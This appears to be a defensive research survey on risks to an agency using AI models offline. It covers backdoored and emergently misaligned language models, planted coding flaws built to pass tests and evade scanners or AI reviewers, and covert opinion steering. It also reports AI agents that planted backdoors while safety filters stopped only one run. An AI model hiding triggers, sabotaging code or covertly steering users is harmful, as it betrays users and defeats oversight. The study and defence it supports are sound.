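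The broad effect disappeared when Betley, Tan and colleagues changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the purpose of the code mattered. Without that reason, the model may have learned to act like someone who would secretly sabotage a customer, and such a person would behave badly in other ways too.

They also trained a version with a trigger. Its training examples contained insecure code when the request included the trigger and secure code otherwise. The general misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen an ordinary model.

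*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but much stronger on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule for one dataset and found no strong case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but became less misaligned overall.

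An attacker who wants quiet sabotage has reason to avoid emergent misalignment, because an analyst who gets an answer praising tyranny is more likely to report the model than to believe it. The effect could also occur by accident. If an agency fine-tuned its model on old code full of undisclosed flaws, the model might behave as if it had been maliciously trained.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Each fact, such as a taste for Wagner, was harmless by itself and did not identify him. The model nevertheless adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Inspecting the examples one by one would have revealed no reason to reject any of them.

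In an inductive backdoor, the model has to infer both the trigger and the behavior it sets off. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The training data contained neither those goals nor an example of the trigger at work. The model made the connection using information about the films from its earlier training.

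This defeats a search of the training data for bad examples, but the attacker must rely on associations that the model already has. This limit is consistent with Kaneko's theorem that poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that nobody could learn from examples. An auditor with the data and the same general knowledge might guess the connection, but an agency that downloads a finished model normally has only the model's files. The technique is most useful to an outsider whose data must pass someone's inspection. A hostile developer inspects its own data, so it can train the payload directly.

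### Editing a finished model

Training a backdoor into a very large model can take a lot of computing power. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that the trading firm Jane Street apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to train backdoors into three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, for a public puzzle. In late 2026, however, researchers showed that some backdoors need hardly any training.

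Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, altered seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model that Nvidia built for command-line work. A neuron is one small unit of a model's calculation, and the edited layer alone has more than 12,000. The edit used 23 recorded agent runs as examples. The altered model then produced the attacker's command in 98.8 percent of test runs that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The attack worked less often on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, where changing six neurons worked 51 percent of the time with 23 examples and 83.7 percent with about 2,400.

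The researchers call the attack Lazarus. They say Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the attack's central idea on its own in February 2026. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which a backdoored agent repaired a web server normally for three turns and then met the trigger, a refused connection. Refused connections are routine on an isolated network, so the isolation could set off such a backdoor.

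In that demonstration the payload was a command to download and run a program. An air gap would stop the download, but a command that destroys local files needs no network and can be just as short. The method needs about one neuron per token and writes a text fixed in advance. A fixed text isn't enough to weaken a program in a way that suits its particular design, or to slant a forecast about a dispute that has just begun. So this easy method suits blunt payloads, and the experiments with subtler ones still relied on training.

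In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to do all the work of planting backdoors in five vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The agents also designed the triggers, which were changes to an image too faint for a person to see. Each successful run cost less than $30, and successful runs on the image-screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run.

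Three of the models screen images for forbidden content, and the trigger made them rate such images as safe 93 to 100 percent of the time. The other two read text in documents, and the trigger made them return a string the researchers had chosen, whatever the document contained, in 78 to 100 percent of cases. Performance on images without the trigger hardly changed.

The experiments on document-reading models come closest to an agency's situation. An analyst might import a scanned invoice or letter containing a trigger that nobody could see, and the model would then enter a false figure into the agency's records. An attacker would need to get both the edited model and the marked image into the agency, but neither requires an outside connection while the model is in use.

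Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, has worked on backdoors in chat templates, another method that takes few resources. A chat template is a short program that comes with an open model and arranges the user's text into the format the model takes as input. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* shows that someone who distributes a model can put a backdoor in this program without changing the model's parameters. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests on 18 open models. Such a backdoor would cross the air gap on the same drive as the model, but an engineer can read the template to look for it. The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the company announced another backdoor in October 2026.

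### Finding the edits

According to TechRadar, comparing a model with the original reveals even the smallest alteration. An agency that has a clean original can therefore detect tampering in a copy, but the comparison won't reveal a backdoor that a hostile developer built into the original.

Comparing a model with its original is also less informative when others have openly modified it. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals, so finding differences does not prove an attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest looking at the pattern of differences, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many parameters slightly, while their attack changes a few by a lot.

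AI agents can search for that pattern without the original model for comparison. A detector that an agent built for Zeng and colleagues flagged 91.4 percent of edited test models and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of clean ones. For an agency with one suspect model, a flag would raise the odds that the model had been edited about ninefold. But if a site hosted 100,000 models and 100 carried such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of those and about 9,700 clean models, so fewer than 1 percent of the flags would be right.

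Dabholkar and colleagues had better results with an auditing agent that read the parameters without running the models and correctly identified which ones had been edited. But they had edited only five different models. If the agent's only clean cases were the five originals, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Both detectors also look for signs of local editing, which a backdoor spread across many parameters by months of ordinary training might not leave.

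Compressing a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits is a less dependable defence. Organisations often do this so that a model fits on their own machines, and it can disrupt the edits that plant a backdoor. When Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their edited models, some backdoors survived. In other cases the backdoor stopped working, but the model's ordinary answers broke down too.

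### From test models to an agency's servers

Researchers planted every backdoor in these experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that *Sleeper Agents* neither shows that deployed models become deceptive by themselves nor estimates how many malicious releases exist. The same limits apply to the later work. When planting a backdoor costs $30 rather than the price of a training run, more people could do it, which is a reason to check models from unknown sources. The low cost doesn't show how many people have planted one.

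The success rates were also measured under conditions that an attacker might not have. When Zeng and colleagues tried a Lazarus edit with an agent format it had not been fitted to, the model produced exactly the right action only 40 percent of the time. Dabholkar and colleagues traced their lowest result to the shape of the page. One model gave the planted answer on every receipt less than one and a half times as tall as it was wide, but on only 55 percent of receipts two to three times as tall as wide. On the rest of those taller receipts, it gave corrupted versions of the planted answer, which a clerk might well notice.

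An attacker outside an air gap cannot learn of such failures and adjust. But unreliability gives a model's users only limited protection. The 92.7 percent rate that Hu and colleagues measured over 32 attempts could reflect a chance of only 8 percent per attempt, since 1 − 0.92^32 is about 0.93. That chance may be enough for a saboteur who needs a destructive command to run once, if the agency's work supplies the trigger every day, but it is too low for an attacker who needs a particular document to contain a particular falsehood. A payload that appears in one attempt out of twelve is also harder to investigate, because the first few replays may not reproduce it.

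The computer a model runs on can determine whether a payload appears, because different chips round the results of long calculations slightly differently. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that exploits this. With identical parameters, it stayed dormant on an Nvidia processor and ran a command on an Apple one. An outside laboratory could therefore test the right files and still miss the behaviour. CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run, which an agency with its own servers can do.

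## Experiments with deliberately vulnerable code

Code is the most direct way for a maliciously trained model to do harm through what it writes. Slanted advice works only if a reader believes it, but a program runs regardless, and it keeps running after the programmer has closed the conversation or even after the agency has replaced the model. Code can also leave the isolated network, since a manufacturer may ship software written there inside a product to customers whose machines are online.

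### A flaw that passes its tests

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner meant to prevent. When the vulnerability is subtle, the program still works correctly for everyone who uses it as intended.

Suppose the agency asks its model for a web page where employees can look up their own sick-leave records. The program should check that the person has logged in and that the requested record is theirs. The model writes only the login check. Every employee who opens the page sees the right record, so the program passes the obvious tests. But anyone logged in can change the record number in the request and read a colleague's file. Nothing in the code looks wrong, because the fault is a missing line, and honest programmers forget such lines too.

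Every employee with an account is already inside the air gap, so one disloyal colleague could exploit the flaw without any special skill.

Engineers call this a logic bug, meaning the program breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect.

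### Poisoned coding assistants

Researchers planted flaws in coding tools before chatbots wrote programs. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of code while a programmer types. They influenced an autocompleter's suggestions in contexts they chose by adding a few specially written files to its training data, or by fine-tuning the finished model on those files. They also targeted a particular developer or project, making the poisoned autocompleter much more likely to suggest insecure code in that target's files than in anyone else's. The defences they tried were largely ineffective.

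The models tested were small by today's standards, but the targeting would still suit an attack on a closed network, because the target's own files trigger the behaviour.

Developers can scan a model's code suggestions for known flaws. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack designed to get past such scans. It uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that the flaw remains but scanners no longer detect it. The rewritten code evaded both traditional scanners and language models used as reviewers. Reviewing models have improved greatly since 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how today's would do. But attackers can also use the newer models, and can keep rewriting flawed code until their own copy of a reviewing model misses the flaw.

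### What professional developers accepted

An insecure code suggestion has no effect until somebody accepts it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) watched 30 professional developers from three companies at work for *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. The developers averaged ten years of programming experience, and 12 worked mainly in cybersecurity. Ten used a poisoned generator, which writes a block of code in response to a request in English. Ten used a poisoned completion tool, and ten had no AI tool. Oh and colleagues did not tell the developers that the tools were poisoned or what the study's purpose was.

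Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up a domain name's network address. For encryption, the tools suggested a weak method and a key written into the program, where anyone who reads the code can find it. The database suggestion allowed SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The address lookup suggestion allowed command injection, in which such text runs as a command on the computer itself. The triggers were ordinary programming terms that the tasks called for, so the developers supplied them without noticing.

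| Flaw in the finished code | Poisoned generator | Poisoned completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The figures in brackets give the share of developers who took the flaw from the tool's suggestion. Between 70 and 90 percent of developers with the generator accepted each planted flaw. In the database task, the generator did not make this kind of mistake more common, because nine out of ten developers without a tool also made it. The generator made a large difference in tasks that most developers would otherwise have got right.

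Each group had only ten people, so the gap in any single row could be due to chance. Chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 70 percent against 20 percent about 7 percent of the time. With all the tasks combined, the difference between the groups was statistically clear.

The study had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, which makes the cause of that difference harder to identify. Ordinary models also suggested insecure code in 2023, so some of the harm may come from using any assistant. The acceptance rates don't have this problem, because they only measure how often developers accepted the bad code they were shown.

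Security expertise gave participants little protection. None of the eight security specialists with an AI tool ended up with a safe encryption key. One tried to generate a random key, ran into errors, and accepted the fixed key instead because time was short. Most developers with the generator skimmed the suggestion for its logic, and several submitted it once the output looked right. The laboratory conditions may have encouraged this, since the developers received $12 for tasks unrelated to their jobs, and one specialist said he was too rushed to think about security.

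The completion tool did less damage partly because its users went to the web first. Many copied or retyped a whole sample from a page, which left the tool little chance to influence them. Of the developers without a tool, four started from the same web page, which happened to show safe encryption. Developers on an isolated network can't look up samples this way unless the agency keeps a copy of the documentation on that network. Without that copy, they are more likely to ask the model for a first draft, as the generator group did.

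The model in this experiment had 6.1 billion parameters and suggested a few lines of code at a time. Agents now write whole features, so reviewers have far more to read. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers skip careful review of AI-written code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

### How often ordinary models write insecure code

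A developer who does catch a flaw will probably assume that the model made a mistake, which is sensible because ordinary models often make such mistakes.

Veracode, a company that sells software for finding flaws in code, regularly gives models programming tasks without mentioning security, then scans their code for four kinds of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) covers the October 2026 results for 18 models. On average, the models' code passed in 62 percent of tasks and contained a flaw in the other 38 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place, passing 73 percent. In a 2025 Veracode test of more than 100 models on 80 tasks, the models failed in 45 percent of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025).

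The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Veracode's average rose from 56 to 62 percent between July and October 2026, but Veracode also tested 18 models instead of 11, so newer and stronger models may account for part of the rise. Vonk could not reconcile the 62 percent with Veracode's own breakdowns, in which the pass rates for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4 percent, up from about 49 in July. The top score has also barely moved. Veracode (2025) reported 72 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in October 2025, although Veracode (2026) gave the previous record as 68 percent when it announced a new one.

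Pass rates vary widely by type of flaw. In October 2026, models passed 87.4 percent of the time on cryptography and 83.7 percent on SQL injection. They passed only 18 percent of the time on cross-site scripting, in which untrusted text runs as code on a web page, and 12.6 percent on log injection, in which a user can forge log entries because the program writes their text to the log unfiltered. Vonk's explanation is that a model can avoid cross-site scripting by using a standard safe function, but to prevent log injection it has to follow the user's text through the whole program.

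Other studies give different base rates because they measure different things. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a test of four leading models on 200 tasks, paid for by the security company Checkmarx. The models' code worked 83 to 95 percent of the time, but it both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for only 24 to 36 percent of the time. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files that their authors attributed to AI tools. A detectable flaw appeared in 12.1 percent of the files, and the rate was highest in Python. Test designers choose tasks in which a particular flaw can easily occur, while many files in real projects don't handle passwords, databases or web pages. An agency therefore can't take any of these figures as the normal rate for its own work and has to measure that rate itself,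 ideally with several unrelated models.

### How the base rate protects a saboteur

Suppose the agency finds one SQL injection flaw in a program its model wrote. Ordinary models left such a flaw in about 16 percent of Veracode's tasks. If a sabotaged model would do so in 50 percent of them, finding the flaw multiplies the odds of sabotage by 50/16, or about three. An agency that had put the chance of sabotage at one in 1,000 should now put it at about three in 1,000. If ordinary models made this mistake in only one task in 1,000, the same discovery would multiply the odds by 500 and raise the chance to about one in three.

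For the same reason, the model's developer can deny that the flaw was deliberate. It can point to public test results and plausibly say that its competitors' models make the same mistake. The flawed program itself won't show whether the developer intended the flaw.

Ordinary models fail about 87 percent of log injection tasks, so a model that failed every time would hardly stand out. But it would also do the attacker little good, because an ordinary model would usually have left the flaw anyway. The attacker does best with a weakness that is common enough to look like an accident but rare enough that the sabotage changes the outcome. Knowing where the flaw will be is also useful in itself. Anyone who has the model's files can run a private copy, give it the kind of request the agency is likely to make, and study the flaws it tends to produce.

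The base rate of flaws in ordinary code hides sabotage much less well once the agency compares many programs. If two versions of a prompt differ in the right detail, testing each about 150 times gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the flaw rate from 16 to 32 percent. CrowdStrike, a security company, used comparisons of this kind on a released model. Such comparisons can reveal a model's tendencies, but they can't establish whether a particular flaw was deliberate.

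### Scanners and attacks on the running program

The agency can repair a flaw without knowing who intended it, so it can check the code and leave the question of motive open.

A pattern scanner reads source code without running it and looks for constructions that engineers have listed as dangerous, such as an outdated cipher or a user's text pasted into a database query. It takes little enough computing to run on every file. Oh and colleagues planted only well-known kinds of flaws, which engineers can write scanner rules to detect. A scanner will normally not detect the missing ownership check on the sick-leave page, because the code contains no dangerous construction and the scanner has no information about who may read which record. CodeBreaker shows that an attacker can disguise even a listed flaw.

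Veracode's base rates have the same limit because they come from its own scanner and leave out flaws it can't recognise. Vonk gives a small example from his own website, where the search page in one place displays text on the assumption that an outside library has made it safe. None of Veracode's tests would catch a wrong assumption of that sort.

Another approach is to run the program and attack it. BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, does this with the server side of small web applications. A model writes the application, and the benchmark runs ordinary tests to check that it works, then prepared attacks to check whether it can be exploited. On the sick-leave page, a tester would log in as one employee and request another's record. If the record comes back, the ownership check is missing or broken, however innocent the code looks.

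The tester has to think of the attack first, though. A malicious model could also write a check that fails only for one account number or after a certain date, and a short series of attacks would probably miss that condition. This moves the trigger from the model into the program, where random testing is again unlikely to find it.

Engineers can automate the search by fuzzing, which means running a program on millions of varied inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that crash a program or corrupt its memory. But a page that shows a record to the wrong person doesn't crash, so fuzzing misses the error unless someone has written the rule for who may see the record into the test.

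### Review by an unrelated model

A language model can infer what the sick-leave program is for and detect that nothing checks ownership. That makes it better suited than a scanner to finding logic bugs. In December 2026, Anthropic tested four ways of using models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

If the agency asks the model that wrote the code to review it, the same hidden training could make the model approve its own sabotage. A model from an unrelated supplier would be a safer reviewer because it is unlikely to have a matching backdoor. The agency should give this reviewer the code and the original request, but not the first model's explanation of why the code is safe.

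Models from two different suppliers can still miss the same flaws. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4 percent, but if they miss the same flaws, the second reviewer adds nothing. Models learn from much of the same public code, and the low scores on log injection suggest that many have trouble following data through a program. An attacker who knows this can choose flaws that most models overlook.

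Strong models have found serious bugs in software that people had reviewed for years. But category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a report on the software behind the cryptocurrency network Monad, describes bugs that formal verification found but leading models missed in trials.

Models also misjudge how severe a flaw is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model gave 14 of 27 bugs the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those ratings were too high. The article explains that severity depends on how and where people run the software, which is hard to tell from the source code. An agency with more warnings than its staff can check could spend its time on harmless ones before reaching a planted flaw further down the list.

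### What a proof covers

A test checks only the cases that somebody tries, while formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. Someone writes the property in a precise language, someone constructs a proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step.

For the sick-leave page, the property could be:

for every user u and every record r, if the program shows r to u, then u owns r.

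A program lacks this property if it has no ownership check, or if its check fails on a single date in 2031. The proof attempt would fail in both cases. This addresses the conditional flaws that attacks and fuzzing tend to miss, because the property must hold for every user and every record under all conditions, however rare.

The agency does not need to trust whoever writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model has to try again. So a suspect model could write both a program and its proof, provided that the agency runs a checker it trusts and controls the statement that the model has to prove.

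Until recently, few organisations could afford formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

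The proofs concern the compiled program that the machine runs, so they would catch a memory error added by the compiler. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specified entry points and assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, they establish that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Thompson's doctored login program would still pass, because it lets the intruder in without crashing, and so would the sick-leave page.

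The bugs that remain in a verified program tend to be outside the verified code, as a test of the file-compression program lean-zip shows. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip along with proofs in the proof language Lean, including one that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the program for a weekend. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory error in the verified code. It found one bug in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and another in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

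The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, because a decompressor that also did nothing would give back the original. Ruling that out requires a further statement about the size or format of the output.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easy to produce, the hard part is now choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but the sick-leave page supports their claim. Suppose the agency has proved that the program shows records only to their owners. If the program also lets any user change the name in the owner field, an employee can enter their own name on a colleague's record and then read it. The proof remains valid because it doesn't cover who may change that field. A maliciously trained model asked to draft the list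 of properties could leave out the restriction on changing owners, and the omission would look like an ordinary oversight. The agency's own staff therefore have to decide what the program must never do, and write that down before they see the model's code.

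## Steering opinion: experiments with people and measurements of released models

The agency can test a program by attacking it, and can require proof of some of its properties, but it has no comparable way to check an analyst's judgement of what a foreign ministry intends or whether a supplier will still be dependable in three years. If the model has biased that judgement, the assessment will look like any other.

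### Four ways to steer a reader

An analyst at the agency has to recommend whether to renew a contract with a foreign supplier. If a maliciously trained model argued openly for renewal, the analyst would see the argument and could ask a colleague for the other side.

The model could instead help with the draft and slant the wording, so that three late deliveries become "some early delays". The analyst could catch this by comparing the draft with the delivery records, but people seldom check every phrase of a text they asked for.

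Omission is harder to catch. If the model summarises an audit and leaves out the page about a failed inspection, every sentence of the summary can be true. An analyst who reads the summary instead of the audit won't notice that anything is missing.

A refusal to discuss the supplier at all is the easiest form of steering to notice. It takes up the analyst's time, and the analyst may leave the subject out of the assessment if no other source is at hand, but the refusal doesn't make the analyst believe anything false.

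Researchers usually measure shifts in opinion in points on a scale from 0 to 100 or in standard deviations, which compare the shift with how much people's answers already vary. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 58 percent of it.

### Drafts that lean one way

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's now long-outdated GPT-3, that suggested the next words as they typed. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for half of these writers and criticise it for the other half.

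People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 percent of those who had written alone. The assistants shifted people's opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than the shift of about 0.5 in their posts.

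The larger figure matters more for an agency. A minister reads the assessment, so slanted wording can influence a decision even if the analyst's opinion never changes.

Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the view the assistant promoted found its suggestions unbalanced, as did only 30 percent of those who disagreed. The slant in the posts was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes.

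In later work with more people, participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* covers two experiments with 2,582 participants, for which the researchers had fixed their analysis in advance. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American reports that most participants did not think the suggestions were biased, and that warning them before or after the task did not weaken the effect.

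Ordinary AI writing help also changes how readers see the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were written with AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more positive when they used AI. They objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. In a further test with 8,798 readers, AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted more. A saboteur's deliberate distortions could pass for these ordinary ones, just as planted flaws in code can pass for ordinary mistakes, because an editor who finds a draft too assertive will probably assume that AI normally writes that way.

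The evidence on omission is less direct. In the *Reactive Writers* (2026) experiment, people accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant chose which ideas they saw. An analyst could weigh every suggestion honestly and still end up with a one-sided paper. The study's design cannot establish cause and effect, and a neutral assistant might not influence writers in this way.

### Open argument

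Experiments on open persuasion are much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in Britain. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

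The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so an attacker who knows nothing about the agency's analysts loses little persuasive power.

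This persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, almost 30 percent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one in the experiments.

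A fact-checker can find false claims, even on a closed network with a decent library. But in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When one model was told to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A careful attacker could probably get much of the same result with true facts chosen to favor one side, which would leave the fact-checker with nothing to correct.

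An attacker who can reach the agency only through a downloaded file has to put the persuasiveness into the model's parameters. One method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried suits such an attacker poorly because the agency would also have to run a second model. They trained this second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, had the first model write at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations changes the parameters, but it brought no measurable gain. A developer's own post-training can do more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points, though outsiders cannot see which part of OpenAI's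 training caused the difference.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people each talked to a model that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The conversations mostly affected people who had opposed the model's candidate. According to 404 Media, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In all three countries, models arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

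Models have since become better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and reports that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word text. The disagreement makes little difference to the agency, because its analysts often read summaries instead of debating with the model, and even in the larger study a short text had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

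Knowing that a model is arguing for something only partly protects people from being persuaded. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a model tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that merely labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*).

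### Decisions about money

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether biased models can change people's decisions as well as their opinions. Its 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, played a mayor dividing leftover city funds among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each person proposed a split, sent it to a model for feedback, exchanged at least three messages with the model and then made a final split. Hidden instructions made the model liberal, conservative or neutral.

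Democrats who used the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5. Recognising the bias did not reduce its effect. People who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less, but Fisher and colleagues did not assign that knowledge at random, so something else about those people may explain the difference.

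The experiment used imaginary money and an old model, GPT-3.5. Still, its set-up is closer to office work than a debate is, because people brought a plan and asked for comments. In 48 percent of cases, they asked the model what it thought of the budget.

In a second task, participants asked the model about political subjects that few of them knew. On subjects that liberals tend to favour, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the supposedly neutral model also moved participants from both parties in the liberal direction. A tester who uses an ordinary model as the unslanted standard could likewise underestimate a slant that both models share.

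### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, participants were paid to interact with a persuasive model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service on two released models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had American voters use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight more weeks.

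The first group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, but the third group also had a single conversation at the end in which a model openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert steering shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert steering would swing the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

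The covert attempt failed largely because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income, doing so in about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention the subject, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, four in ten people never saw a mention. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

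The rarity of persuasive conversations only partly explains the small effect. Among people who had such a conversation because of the instruction, the estimated shift was still just 0.068. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had over twice as many of these conversations, but their opinions shifted no more. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

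### Analysts who use one model every day

The main obstacle in this experiment was getting the topic into the conversation. An analyst who covers a particular country asks about it all day, so a model with a slant on that country doesn't have to bring it up.

Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to this situation in the third week, before the main experiment began. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a balanced account and followed a hidden instruction to present social media favourably to the others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations among 2,922 people, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This is about five times the effect of the covert steering on basic income and about half that of the open argument. Velez and colleagues regard the test as similar to open persuasion because they had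 directed people to the topic, but an analyst's job also directs the analyst to a topic.

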